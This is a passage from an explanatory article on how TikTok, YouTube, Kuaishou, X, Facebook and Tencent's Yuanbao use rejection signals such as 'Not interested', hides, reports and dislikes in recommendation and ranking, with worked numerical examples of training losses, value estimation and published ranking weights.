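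How a feed should treat a press of "Not interested" depends on whether the press was evidence of the user's taste or an instruction. Newer evidence should usually outweigh older evidence, while an instruction should stand until the user withdraws it. The press alone doesn't show which the user intended. TikTok also offers keyword filters, which are closer to a standing instruction. TikTok could ask people who return to a rejected topic whether they want more of it. Asking is most justified for subjects such as betting, where a wrong guess could do lasting harm.

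Betting returned least often in the experiment, perhaps mainly because accounts had few chances to revive the topic rather than because TikTok was cautious about it. An account without an interest in betting saw only about three betting videos in 200, so an account that had successfully rejected the topic would have had very few to watch. The researchers had limited the second phase to 200 videos partly to avoid removing a topic so completely that the third phase had nothing to test.

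### Training a recommender on rejections

Audits can show how a feed responds to rejections, but not how the recommender learned to respond. *Learning from Negative User Feedback and Measuring Responsiveness for Sequential Recommenders* (Wang, Halpern and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that Google tested on a short-form platform with billions of users. On that platform, a retrieval model picks hundreds of candidates from an enormous collection of videos, and a ranking model then decides which to show. Companies often leave rejections to the ranking model, as X does with its negative ranking weights. But if the retrieval model never learns from rejections, it can keep filling the list with unwanted videos, and the ranking model will show some of them.

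Retrieval models usually learn only from successes. Given a user's history, the model assigns each video a probability p of being the one to recommend, and training raises p for videos that the user went on to enjoy. Google added a second term for videos that the user rejected:

loss = − Σ (enjoyed videos) r × log p − Σ (rejected videos) w × log(1 − p)

The loss is the quantity that training is meant to reduce. The first sum shrinks as the model becomes more likely to recommend what the user enjoyed. The second shrinks as the model becomes less likely to recommend what the user rejected, so the researchers call this sum a "not-to-recommend" loss. The weights r and w determine how much each example counts.

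Suppose a model gives a cooking video a probability of 0.5, a boxing video 0.3 and a chess video 0.2. The user enjoyed the chess video and disliked the boxing one, and both weights are 1. With natural logarithms, the loss is −log 0.2 − log 0.7, or about 1.97. If training raises chess to 0.4, the other two must fall by a total of 0.2, because the probabilities add up to 1. Taking the 0.2 from cooking reduces the loss to 1.27, while taking it from boxing reduces it to 1.02. Without the term for the disliked video, both changes would give a loss of 0.92, so the loss would not favor lowering boxing over lowering cooking.

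It would be simpler to treat a rejected video like an enjoyed one but with a negative weight, but log p falls without limit as p approaches zero. Training could therefore keep reducing the loss by lowering p for videos that the model would almost never recommend anyway. The slope of log p is 1/p, which is a million when p is one in a million, and slopes that large can make training unstable. The slope of −log(1 − p) is 1/(1 − p), which stays close to 1 for unlikely videos.

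Google tested the method on live users. On the homepage, the share of recommendations that people disliked fell by 2.44% compared with a model that ignored dislikes. Repeated dislikes of the same creator fell by 9.60%. Including a user's past dislikes in the model's input, without training it to avoid disliked videos, reduced the dislike rate by only 0.34%, which was not statistically significant.

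The dislike rate could have fallen because the model learned to avoid whatever prompts people to press "dislike", without making them any happier, but other measures make that less likely. The number of users who dismissed a recommendation fell by 2.05%, although the researchers had not trained the model on dismissals, and the number of viewers fell by only 0.14%. In the platform's full-screen feed, viewing that Google's satisfaction model classed as satisfied stayed the same, while unsatisfied viewing fell by 0.35%.

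The researchers also used simulated users to measure how the model responds to a single dislike, because real people's behaviour changes in many ways at once. Each simulated user consumed 49 recommended videos and then watched a fiftieth for a long time, disliking it in one version of the simulation but not in the other. The dislike cut the share of next recommendations with similar content by 60.8%, and the share from the same creator by 64.1%. When the model had dislikes only as part of the user's history, both reductions were about 23%.

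These reductions are much larger than the live ones because the simulation measured only one model's output immediately after a dislike. The live figures covered everything people saw, including many recommendations unrelated to any earlier dislike, and the ranking stage already handled dislikes in both versions of the system. For the same reason, the 60.8% reduction does not contradict Mozilla's 12% for dislikes, which describes the finished feed over weeks and months.

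Google then added skips, which are far more common than dislikes, to the training. Its measure of overall enjoyment rose by 0.40%, and repeated skips of the same creator fell by 1.44%. The number of people active for at least an hour a day rose by 0.61%, which is clearly in Google's interest, though it is less clear that it is in users' interest.

### How few rejections there are

The 40 presses that worked so well on YouTube are far more than most users would ordinarily make. The Kuaishou users who flagged anything watched 7,417 videos on average in the month that De Toni and colleagues studied, and 60% of them flagged at most one video in 1,000. A viewer who watched that average number each month and flagged one in 1,000 would need more than five months to reach 40 presses, which would probably be spread over many topics.

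One reason is that many people do not know the buttons exist. Liu and colleagues surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube and adjusted the results to match the age and gender of the country's adult YouTube users. About 44% had not known about "Not interested" and about 65% had not known about "Don't recommend channel", compared with only 6% for the dislike button. People who had used the buttons against unwanted recommendations rated the effectiveness of "Don't recommend channel" at 4.1 out of 5 on average and "Not interested" at 3.4. For the automated accounts, "Not interested" was the more effective of the two. People may find it easier to notice that a channel has disappeared than that a topic has become less common.

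The effort required also affects how often people give feedback. Mozilla's extra button took one click, while YouTube's own controls took at least two from a recommendation. Volunteers with the extra button gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 for those without it, but people varied so much that this difference was not statistically significant. Among volunteers who had given feedback no more than 50 times, the rates were 50 and 23, a significant difference. Even the lower rates are many times higher than is typical on Kuaishou, but Mozilla's count includes dislikes, and people who install an extension to stop recommendations are probably more willing than most to complain.

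In October 2026, *YouTube's war on the Dislike button appears to be far from over* (Oberoi, 2026) reported that some users had to open a menu to find the dislike button on regular videos. YouTube denied that it was hiding the button, according to *YouTube says it's not hiding the dislike button* (Schoon, 2026). If an extra step reduces presses as much as Mozilla's experiment suggests, moving the button into a menu could make dislikes fall sharply even if the videos didn't improve.

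A recommender that relied on viewing time to make up for the missing presses would miss many rejections. De Toni and colleagues found that people on Kuaishou watched about the same proportion of a video whether or not they flagged it. Kuaishou also failed to act on some of the presses it received. About 8% of the users who flagged videos saw at least one of them again.

De Toni and colleagues propose a way to give users a guarantee, based on a statistical method called conformal risk control. The platform sets a limit on the average share of recommendations that users will flag. It then tests different minimum scores on data from past users, and removes any video that scores below the minimum. With n past users and a limit of α, it picks the lowest minimum score that satisfies

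(n / (n + 1)) × share flagged by past users + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ α

The second term allows for the next user flagging everything. With 999 past users and a limit of 1%, the share flagged by past users can be at most about 0.9%. With only 99 past users, the second term equals the 1% limit, so no flagged video may remain.

Strict limits can leave too few videos to recommend, so the researchers filled the gaps with videos the person had already seen and not flagged. At first this broke the guarantee, because some people flagged a video on the second viewing. The guarantee held again once the researchers excluded videos the person had skipped immediately the first time. Replacing videos instead of just removing them kept the recommendations more relevant, though it still removed some videos people would have liked.

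The guarantee applies to the average across users and assumes that future users behave like past ones. Because everyone gets the same minimum score, people who flag a lot make the filter stricter than other users need. The limit also counts only videos that people flag, not unwanted ones they skip, so a platform could meet it more easily by making the button harder to find.

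## Twitter and X: rejected posts as a measure of value

Even if users rarely press the button to reject a post, a company can use those presses to interpret more common behaviours, provided the presses are reliable. A reply may come from a delighted reader or a furious one, so a count of replies doesn't show how many people were glad to see a post. But if people who reply to posts hardly ever go on to reject them, most were probably glad to see them. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) turned this reasoning into a statistical method in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* and tried it on millions of users of Twitter, which became X in 2023. Their paper is probably the strongest case for trusting these presses.

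### Value as a hidden variable

The study examined notifications rather than the main feed. Twitter's software picked posts that might interest a user and sent notifications about them, usually less than one a day. Users could open a notification from the phone's home screen or click it in the app's notifications tab, and then, for example, like the post, reply to it or follow a link. In the tab they could also choose "See less often", with or without opening the notification first.

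Nobody at Twitter could observe whether a user valued a notification. The researchers represented this with a hidden variable, V, which is 1 if the user valued the notification and 0 if not. They wanted to know the probability of value given everything the user did:

P(V = 1 | all behaviours)

A recommender could then favour posts with a high probability of value over posts that merely attract clicks.

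To connect V with behaviour, the researchers used "See less often" as an anchor, a behaviour whose meaning they took as known. They assumed that a user who chose it never valued the notification, so P(V = 1 | "See less often") = 0. The method also works with a small probability instead of zero, or with a positive anchor whose probability is close to 1. Because the researchers assumed nothing about the other notifications, which users may have loved, ignored or never noticed, the method suits a button that few people press.

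### Conditions for a reliable anchor

The rest of the model is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means the first directly affects the probability of the second. Arrows run from V to nearly every behaviour. Others link one behaviour to another, such as clicking to replying, because users had to open a notification before they could reply. The anchor has to meet three conditions.

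For presses to contain information about V, users who valued a notification must press at a different rate from those who didn't.

A press must also have no effect on the other behaviours in the model. Milli and colleagues argue that explicit rejection is usually the last thing a user does with a post. Under this condition, a reply gives no further information about how likely a press is once the model accounts for V and for the behaviours that lead directly to a press, such as clicking.

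Finally, users who clicked a notification before pressing the button must be exactly as unlikely to have valued it as users who pressed without clicking. The researchers argue that this holds because people give such strong feedback only when they are sure of their judgement.

### Working backwards from presses

If the conditions hold, we can calculate from the number of presses how many notifications users didn't value. Here is an invented example with two behaviours, clicking and replying. Suppose Twitter sends a million notifications.

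The calculation needs two more inputs. The first is the share of all notifications that users value. Milli and colleagues assumed this was half, which leaves 500,000 unvalued notifications. The second is how often people click notifications they don't value. The researchers estimated this from notifications that Twitter had sent at random, assuming that users valued none of them. If people clicked 14% of the random notifications, they would also have clicked 14% of the 500,000 unvalued ones, or 70,000.

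Suppose that people clicked 200,000 of the million notifications and chose "See less often" on 1,400 of those. All 1,400 presses must belong to the 70,000 notifications that people clicked but didn't value, so the press rate in that group is 2%, and each press stands for 50 unvalued notifications. Suppose also that people replied after 20,000 of the clicks, and that they also chose "See less often" on 40 of those notifications. About 40 × 50 = 2,000 were therefore unvalued and the other 18,000 were valued, so a reply raises the probability that a person valued the notification from 50% to 90%.

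The same calculation works for notifications that nobody clicked. If 4,300 of 430,000 such notifications received a press, the rate is 1%, and each press stands for 100 unclicked notifications.

| What the user did | Notifications | Presses | Estimated unvalued | Probability of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked and replied | 20,000 | 40 | 2,000 | 90% |
| Clicked without replying | 180,000 | 1,360 | 68,000 | 62% |
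| Did not click | 800,000 | 4,300 | 430,000 | 46% |

For a notification that itself received a press, the probability is assumed to be zero. The multiplication resembles the correction for selection in the Yahoo ratings, except that the press rates come from assumptions about value rather than from a sample of users' opinions.

### What the model learned

Milli and colleagues fitted the full model to three days of data. The table shows some of the estimates, along with those from an earlier version of the model that had no arrow from clicking or opening a notification to pressing "See less often".

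| What the user did | Probability of value, full model | Probability of value, earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| Opted out of home-screen notifications | 0 | 0 |
| Clicked the notification in the tab | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Opened it from the home screen | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Watched a video | 0.77 | 0.25 |
| Followed a link | 0.84 | 0.32 |
| Replied | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| Liked the post | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Reposted it | 0.96 | 0.72 |
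| Lingered more than 20 seconds | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| Quoted it in a new post | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The order matters more than the exact values, because the values depend on the assumption that users value half of all notifications.

The researchers expected every behaviour except opting out to raise the probability above one half. In the earlier version, most behaviours lowered it because people pressed more often after opening a notification, probably because they had to see the post before they could judge it. In the invented example, the press rate across all 500,000 unvalued notifications is 1.14%. Applying that rate to the 1,400 presses on clicked notifications would give an estimate of about 123,000 unvalued notifications instead of 70,000, and a click would lower the probability of value to 39%. An even simpler version, which assumed that behaviours were related only through V, gave mostly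 negative probabilities, which are impossible.

The full model met the researchers' expectations. It also gave opting out a zero probability of value, so two different ways of rejecting notifications gave the same result. Spending a long time in the app was strong evidence of value when the user had come in by opening the notification (0.91), but weak evidence when the user had clicked it in the tab (0.64), since they were already using the app. A formula with one fixed weight per behaviour couldn't capture that difference.

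These results are less independent than they look. The researchers added the missing arrows after seeing implausible estimates, so the final model is plausible partly because they adjusted it. The estimates for clicking and opening come from the comparison between random and chosen notifications and the assumption that users value half, not from the anchor. In the invented example, a click would have a 65% probability of value regardless of the number of presses.

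Milli and colleagues are open about much of this. They call the comparison with random notifications a rough heuristic. If Twitter had trained its software to get clicks, for instance, people might click the chosen notifications more often for reasons unrelated to value. They also describe their checks as covering only internal structure, meaning whether the results fit together as theory predicts. A handbook on psychological testing lists four other kinds of evidence, which they explain but leave for later work:

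- whether the recorded behaviours are rich enough to capture value at all
- whether people act for the reasons that the model assumes
- whether the estimates agree with outside measures, such as surveys
- what happens when a platform uses them, for example whether more users complain or leave

People's reasons matter most for the anchor. Milli and colleagues decided against using likes because people also like posts to bookmark them or to end a conversation. Interviews with people who chose "See less often" might have turned up similar complications.

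### Pressing out of disagreement

Someone may choose "See less often" on an accurate, well-argued post by a politician they oppose, much as people on Facebook have reported posts as false because they disagreed with them. This fits the central assumption if "value" means what the user wants to see. But if Twitter wanted V to measure how informative or well made a post is, the assumption fails, and a recommender trained on V would learn to hide opposing views. Milli and colleagues accept that the choice of anchor helps to define value, so a platform has to decide what it wants to measure before it picks a button as the anchor.

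Disagreement causes a larger error when people reply without pressing "See less often." Suppose that many of the replies in the example come from people who enjoy an argument. They reply to posts they don't value, but press "See less often" on only 0.5% of them because they would rather keep arguing. Each of the 40 presses then stands for 200 unvalued notifications instead of 50, for a total of 8,000, and the true probability of value after a reply is 60%, not 90%. The numbers of clicks, replies and presses are the same in both cases, so the data can't reveal the error. The error comes from assuming that, once the model accounts for value and clicking, people who reply are as likely to press as anyone else.

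Such people may be common. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 715 X users about their personal values and compared the answers with the posts in their feeds. Stanford HAI reports that people were more likely to engage with content they disagreed with, and that posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to reach the "For You" feed. The study didn't measure how often these people reject posts. But the anchor method was meant to solve the problem of anger, among others, and it can do so only if angry people press the button.

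Quoting illustrates the problem. The method gives quoting a probability of 1 when almost nobody both quotes a post and rejects it. But people often quote a post to ridicule it in front of their followers, and they have little reason to ask for fewer such posts. The figure for lingering also seems too high, because people on Kuaishou watched about the same proportion of a video whether or not they flagged it.

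### Pressing to tidy up

"See less often" is a request about frequency, so a user may press it on a notification they value because they want fewer of them. A moderate number of such presses does little harm. If one press in ten on the clicked notifications in the example came from someone who valued them, the estimate for replies would rise from 90% to about 95%, because the model had counted some valued notifications as unvalued. A reply would still be much stronger evidence than a click.

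That result assumes that people tidy at the same rate whatever else they do. They may instead tidy away notifications about close friends, whose posts they see anyway and often reply to. The extra presses would then be mainly on posts with replies, and the model would underrate replies in particular.

Tidying also casts doubt on the condition that a press has no effect on other behaviours. Someone who clears out the notifications tab without opening anything will probably never click or reply to those posts, partly because of the press itself. A user who opened a notification from the home screen and never saw it in the tab had no chance to press. The propensity for those notifications was zero, so any inference about them has to come from people who used the tab.

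### The weights Twitter published in 2023

In the main feed, Twitter treated rejection as one of many penalties in ranking posts, not as the definition of value. The company sets the weight of each predicted action in its ranking formula, whereas the anchor method learns from data how much each behaviour should count.

Twitter released much of its recommendation code on 31 March 2023. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, analysed the release in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (2023), and considered the formula the most important thing in it. The weights were not in the code. Twitter kept them separately because it adjusted them often, and it had already updated the published file once by the time he wrote. Partridge (2026), in *How the X (Twitter) Algorithm Works in 2026*, gives the figures from April 2023. With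 most of the positive terms left out, the formula was

score = 0.5 × P(like) + 1 × P(repost) + 13.5 × P(reply) + … − 74 × P(negative feedback) − 369 × P(report)

"Negative feedback" was a single prediction that covered asking to see a post less often and muting or blocking its author. The formula therefore treated a mild request about one post the same as cutting off its author completely.

If the model predicts a 100% chance that a viewer will like a post, a predicted 1-in-738 chance that the same viewer will report it is enough to cancel the like. Many readers divided 369 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 738 likes, which again confuses predictions about one viewer with counts of past actions. Because a probability can't exceed 1, the like term adds at most 0.5 to a post's score for any viewer, no matter how many people have liked it.

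A single past report changes the model's predictions only slightly, because it is one training example among a vast number. An organised campaign of reports could affect training more, or could influence moderation systems outside the formula, as *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out.

Narayanan welcomed the large negative weight because it meant that users could improve their feeds by spending some time rejecting posts. He also warned against treating a post's score as a measure of its reach. Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but their reach could grow by less or more than that, depending on the competing posts and how users responded. Similarly, a large penalty shows that Twitter took predicted rejection seriously, but not how many posts it pushed out of people's feeds.

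### The weights in X's current code

The code X released in 2026 replaces the single "negative feedback" prediction with separate ones for "not interested", mute and block, alongside the one for reports. A transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, makes the predictions from the viewer's past engagement. X (2026) described the May version by giving the formula and the list of actions, but not the weights. On 13 August X added a configuration file with working weights, as Antipov reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026). The current weights are now public, but Partridge's guide, updated in October, still recommends the 2023 figures as the best available.

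*X published the real rules of reach* (2026) lists the August values. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick analyses a release from after 24 November and reports that X has since changed some of them.

| Predicted action | April 2023 | August 2026 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Not interested | −74 (with mute and block) | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Mute author | −74 (with the other two) | −58.8 | −58.8 |
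| Block author | −74 (with the other two) | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 | −234 |

X raised the penalty for "not interested" four times between August and the latest release, by 29% in total. Over the same period, the weight of a like rose by 42%, so the penalty fell from the equivalent of 86 likes to 79. Mick presents the latest change as increasing the penalty, which is true compared with the week before.

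The weights are also a poor guide to how serious X considers each action. *X published the real rules of reach* cites a comment in the code that the weights reflect both how much X values an action and how often it happens. A block has a smaller weight than "not interested", although blocking is more drastic. X may expect the two actions at different rates, or it may have found that the lower weight worked better in tests, but the published weights aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

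Large weights also magnify prediction errors. If the model overestimates the chance of a report by a tenth of a percentage point, the score falls by 0.234, nearly half of what a like predicted with certainty added in August. Reports need a large weight because they are rare, but their rarity also gives the model relatively few examples from which to learn such small probabilities accurately.

Very negative predictions have a limited effect. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, when the predicted unwelcome actions outweigh the welcome ones, X compresses the post's score into a narrow band just above zero. The post then ranks below every post with a non-negative total, and the worst posts stay at the bottom of the band. Separate filters remove posts for spam or violence.

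Mutes and blocks have a second, much more certain effect. Before scoring posts, X removes those by authors the viewer has muted or blocked and those containing the viewer's muted keywords. A mute or block therefore works as an instruction for that viewer's feed, and the model can also use it as evidence when predicting how people will react to other authors. X lists no such filter for "not interested". Pressing it changes the model's predictions, but similar posts can still appear if the predicted likes and replies outweigh the risk of another rejection.

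## Facebook: hidden posts, false-news reports and posts judged bad for the world

Facebook found in 2015 that a rejection can mean different things depending on who makes it, though Milli and colleagues later assumed that it always means the same thing. Over the next five years the company, now called Meta, also found that asking people what they don't want is a poor way to learn what is false or harmful.

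### People who hide almost everything

Tas and Wang (2015), in *A Better Understanding of "Hide"*, announced a change in how Facebook interprets its "hide" button. Most people hide a post only occasionally, usually because they didn't want to see it. But a small group hides a great many posts, and some of them hide almost everything in their feed, including posts they have liked or commented on. The Korean blogger knight76, summarising a press report, put this group at about 5% of users and wrote that they hide posts to mark them as read, as they would in Gmail.

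In an invented example, Anna and Ben each see 10,000 posts, of which 1,000 are unwanted. Anna hides few of the unwanted posts, and Ben hides nearly all of them.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted posts hidden, out of 1,000 | 50 | 980 |
| Other posts hidden, out of 9,000 | 9 | 8,550 |
| Chance that a hidden post is unwanted | 85% | 10.3% |
| Chance that a post left in place is unwanted | 9.6% | 4.3% |

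Before Anna or Ben reacts to a post, there is a 10% chance that it is unwanted. If Anna hides it, the chance rises to 85%, because she is 50 times as likely to hide an unwanted post as any other. Ben is only 1.03 times as likely, so a hide from him barely changes the chance. The few posts he doesn't hide are more informative.

Ben's hides also make Anna's harder to interpret. If one user in 20 behaves like Ben and the rest behave like Anna, users like Ben produce 89% of all hides, and only 18% of hidden posts are unwanted. A model that didn't account for who hid each post would treat hiding as a weak signal for everyone.

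Facebook therefore gave hides less weight only for the small group. These users then saw more posts from their friends and from pages they followed. Since they hide most of what they see, Facebook expected total hides to rise, so a company that judged its feed by that total would have rejected the change.

Some people may hide many posts because their feed is full of posts they hate, so it would be a mistake to discount feedback from everyone who hides a lot. Hiding posts after liking them is better evidence that a person uses the hide button for something other than showing dislike.

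### Reports that a story is false

Earlier in 2015, Facebook had added an option to report a story as false, which people could reach when they hid it. Users reported scams and deliberately misleading news two and a half times as often as other links, according to Social Media Today (2015). That is less useful than it sounds. If 2% of the links people see are hoaxes, a ratio of 2.5 means that only about 5% of reports concern hoaxes:

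(0.02 × 2.5) / (0.02 × 2.5 + 0.98 × 1) ≈ 0.05

By 2018 Facebook was using a model to predict whether an independent fact-checker would rate a post false. According to Facebook's *How People Help Fight False News* (2018), the model combined users' reports with other clues, such as comments from disbelieving readers and whether the page had often shared false news before. Facebook used these predictions to decide which posts to send to fact-checkers, who could choose what to check. A report alone couldn't start a check, because the person reporting might merely disagree with the post or dislike whoever had posted it. A "false" rating reduced later views of a story by 80% on average, according to Facebook's *Responding to The Guardian* (2018).

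In August that year, The Washington Post's *Facebook rating trustworthiness of users* (2018) revealed that Facebook also scored the people who sent reports, on a scale from zero to one. Tessa Lyons, the product manager responsible for fighting misinformation, told the newspaper that people often reported a story as false because they disagreed with its premise or wanted to hurt a particular publisher. Facebook called the idea of a centralised "reputation" score "just plain wrong", as MarTech's *Facebook to WaPo* reported, but it did not deny scoring reports. AFP's *Facebook flags users who try to 'game' fact-checking effort* (2018) describes a narrower measure of how reliably a person reported untrue posts. Someone who repeatedly reported accurate stories as false would move towards zero. The score was one of many signals Facebook used to decide which reported posts fact-checkers would see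 first.

Facebook could score these reports because fact-checkers judged the posts independently of the user. It had no similar check for hides, since only Ben can say whether he wanted a post. At best, it could look for contradictions in his behaviour.

The score can only use stories that fact-checkers have rated, so someone who spots false stories on subjects that fact-checkers seldom cover gets little credit. It also measures accuracy rather than fairness, so a partisan who reports only the other side's false stories could earn an excellent score.

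### "Bad for the world"

In 2020 Facebook also asked users whether they considered particular posts good or bad for the world. The answers can differ sharply from hides and false-news reports. If a post in a parents' group recommends a useless remedy for a dangerous illness, members who believe it will neither hide nor report it, although it could harm their children. Many people may hide a truthful report about a famine even though they think it important that others read it.

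| What Facebook collected | What the user is judging | How someone could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Hide | I do not want this | Compare it with the user's other behaviour |
| False-news report | This is false | Ask a fact-checker |
| "Bad for the world" answer | This is harmful to others | Study the post's effects, which is rarely practical |

*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) described the project in The New York Times. Users were more likely to call a post bad for the world if it had reached many people. Facebook then trained a model to predict which posts users would judge this way and tested two versions of a penalty that moved such posts down the feed.

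The first version made objectionable posts less visible, but an internal summary said the results were good "except that it led to a decrease in sessions," meaning people opened Facebook less often. The second version applied a weaker penalty to a larger set of posts. It left more objectionable material in people's feeds but did not reduce visits or time spent on Facebook. Facebook adopted the second version. The Times gave no figures for these effects, so it is unclear how much more objectionable material Facebook accepted, or how large a loss of visits it avoided. A spokesman said that Facebook never changes the feed solely because of the effect on time spent.

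The fall in visits may mean that people enjoyed some of the posts that they or others considered harmful. It may also mean that the model demoted many harmless posts. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, drew on leaked Facebook documents and a workshop with staff from seven platforms. One platform said its predictions of survey answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers. Such predictions explain only about 4% of the variation in the answers, so a strong penalty based on them would wrongly demote many posts.

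A short test can also exaggerate how much a quality change reduces use. When Facebook removed some quality rules from the feeds of a random group of users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered after three months. Lindsay argued in *Facebook Has a Recipe For Better Social Media* that Facebook should accept a short-term loss and train its feed on surveys like this one.

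But the loss might have lasted. In *Ranking by Engagement*, Cunningham (2023) distinguishes low-quality posts, such as clickbait, from sensitive ones, such as abuse or extremely partisan politics. Removing clickbait often makes people visit more, because clickbait disappoints them, while removing sensitive posts often makes them visit less. The "bad for the world" posts probably included both kinds.

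Cunningham, a former Facebook employee, also says that platforms try several wordings of a survey question and keep one whose answers match their own measures of quality and sensitivity. This is a reason to doubt that the survey was an independent test of harm. On this account, Facebook chose the question partly because users' answers supported demoting posts it already wanted to demote, and it could then present the decision as following users' wishes.

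More personal questions can also reduce harmful material. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted answers to a "worth your time" survey to rank political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Cunningham writes that people often rate misinformation as "worth my time", but even a question that is a poor guide to truth can improve a feed that otherwise relies on predicted comments and shares.

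A Facebook analysis from 2022 found that people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. But when Facebook trained a model to predict dislike, partly from clicks on the "X" that dismisses a post, and used it in ranking, "viral inflammatory content" became 8–10% less common. Ratings of whether posts were worth people's time rose by 3.3%. Dislike and harm therefore overlap enough that predicting dislike can help reduce harm.

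### Agreement across groups

People surveyed about harm may call a post harmful because it comes from their political opponents. Many already use Facebook's buttons this way. According to Pew survey data reported by Time, 44% of consistent liberals and 31% of consistent conservatives had hidden, blocked or dropped someone over a political post they disagreed with. If one side answers more surveys, or is quicker to see harm, a model trained on the average answer will demote more of the other side's posts.

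One response is to act only when people who usually disagree give the same answer. Suppose 70% of the people who answer belong to group A and 30% to group B. When someone in group B writes a political post, 80% of group A but only 10% of group B judge it bad for the world. Half of each group judge a scam bad for the world.

| Post | Group A: "bad" | Group B: "bad" | Average of all answers | Lower of the two groups |
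|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political post | 80% | 10% | 59% | 10% |
| Scam | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A penalty based on the average would be larger for the political post than for the scam, but one based on whichever group objects less would be five times as large for the scam as for the political post.

Some evidence supports the idea. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2020 Facebook study in which comments that attracted a politically mixed audience tended to be much higher quality than those that attracted a uniform one. Twitter applies a similar rule to fact-checking notes that users write and rate, and its researchers found that notes with support from diverse raters were more helpful. Both results concern approval. The most relevant evidence on rejection comes from 2022, when Facebook added up negative reactions from diverse users for each account that posted. This identified accounts with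 low-quality posts, and a survey measure of quality shifted by more than 2%.

Requiring agreement also makes a signal harder to manipulate, since one side can't sway it alone. Facebook faced this risk with a tool it had built to demote posts that provoke many hateful comments. It used the tool only in groups, not on pages. Two people familiar with the discussions told the Times that the policy team feared the tool would mainly affect right-wing publishers. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge, disputed this and said that opponents could have used the tool to reduce a page's reach by filling it with toxic comments.

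Requiring agreement between groups reduces the number of posts that Facebook demotes for partisan reasons, but it has the serious drawback of protecting some harmful ones. Members of a minority may recognise a coded insult that nobody else notices, and a filter that requires objections from other groups will leave it up. Two opposed groups may also share a prejudice against a third, in which case neither may object to posts that attack it.

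### What Meta's ranking systems predict now

Meta's recent descriptions of its feeds give much more detail on users rejecting posts they don't want to see than on users judging posts harmful. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, updated in June 2026, lists the chance that someone will click the "X" on a post among the system's significant predictions. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, updated the same month, does the same for hiding a short video and for asking to see fewer like it. Tubefilter's *Meta's TikTok-ification continues with a new algorithm for Facebook Reels* (2025) reported that Facebook also added a "Not Interested" button to these videos in October 2025. For posts from friends and followed pages, Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* lists hiding and reporting as controls, but most of the predictions it lists are about scrolling past posts or engaging with them.

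An undated overview by Meta gives a longer list and sorts it into three groups by how often the feed uses each prediction. The most-used group includes predictions of whether someone will want to see more or less from whoever shared the post. Hiding is in the second group and reporting in the third. Predicted hides, reports and angry reactions move a post down. The list includes "worth your time" but not "bad for the world". Facebook may still use the latter, since Meta deliberately reveals less about how it identifies problematic posts.

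Meta's newest survey also asks about personal taste. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) explains that Facebook shows randomly chosen viewers a single question, which asks them to rate from 1 to 5 how well the video they have just watched matches their interests. Meta weights the answers to correct for who receives the survey and who ignores it, then trains a model to predict them. When the model predicts that a video matches someone's interests, it is right 63.2% of the time, compared with 48.3% for the rules it replaced.

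In tests on more than 10 million users, Facebook became noticeably better at avoiding videos that people found uninteresting. Low ratings fell by 6.84% and engagement rose by 5.2%. Violations of Meta's content rules, which are a narrow measure of harm, fell by only 0.34%.

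## Tencent's Yuanbao: how rarely users press dislike, and whether models can predict it

Facebook can show one post to millions of people and compare their reactions, but a chat assistant usually writes a reply for one person, so if that person doesn't rate it, nobody does. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied how often users of Yuanbao, an assistant from the Chinese technology company Tencent, press dislike on a reply, and whether language models can predict which replies get a dislike.

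### Sixty-five dislikes in 40,000 sessions

In 40,000 sampled sessions, the researchers found 65 dislikes, or about one per 615 sessions (0.16%). Most sessions contain several replies, so the share of replies disliked was even lower. The users had all opted in to a programme that let Tencent study their conversations. Such volunteers are probably keener than most to give feedback, so the rate among all users may be lower still.

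At that rate, Tencent would need about 615,000 sessions to collect 1,000 dislikes. A popular assistant can reach that many sessions, so the rarity of dislikes alone doesn't prevent a company from training on them. Rarity is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to learn about a rare topic or a single user.

To find dissatisfaction that users hadn't expressed with the button, the researchers looked at what users did in the turns around a dislike. They turned the patterns into rules, applied the rules to the sessions, and had a language model check the matches. The last column of the table gives invented examples of how each sign could mislead.

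| Sign | Number found | What the rule looks for | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 10,337 | A message almost identical to the previous one | The user wants another riddle |
| Rephrase | 4,773 | A message very similar to the previous one | The user asks about the weather in a second city |
| Skim | 756 | A new message soon after a long reply | The first line answered the question |
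| Complaint | 199 | Set phrases of dissatisfaction | A character in a role-play is complaining |
| Dismissal | 187 | Set phrases of dissatisfaction | The user is joking |
| Dislike | 65 | A press of the button | The user's thumb slipped |

A reply counts as skimmed if the user sends the next message within 0.15 seconds per character of the reply, up to a maximum of 30 seconds. The limit is 15 seconds for a 100-character reply and 30 seconds for any reply of 200 characters or more.

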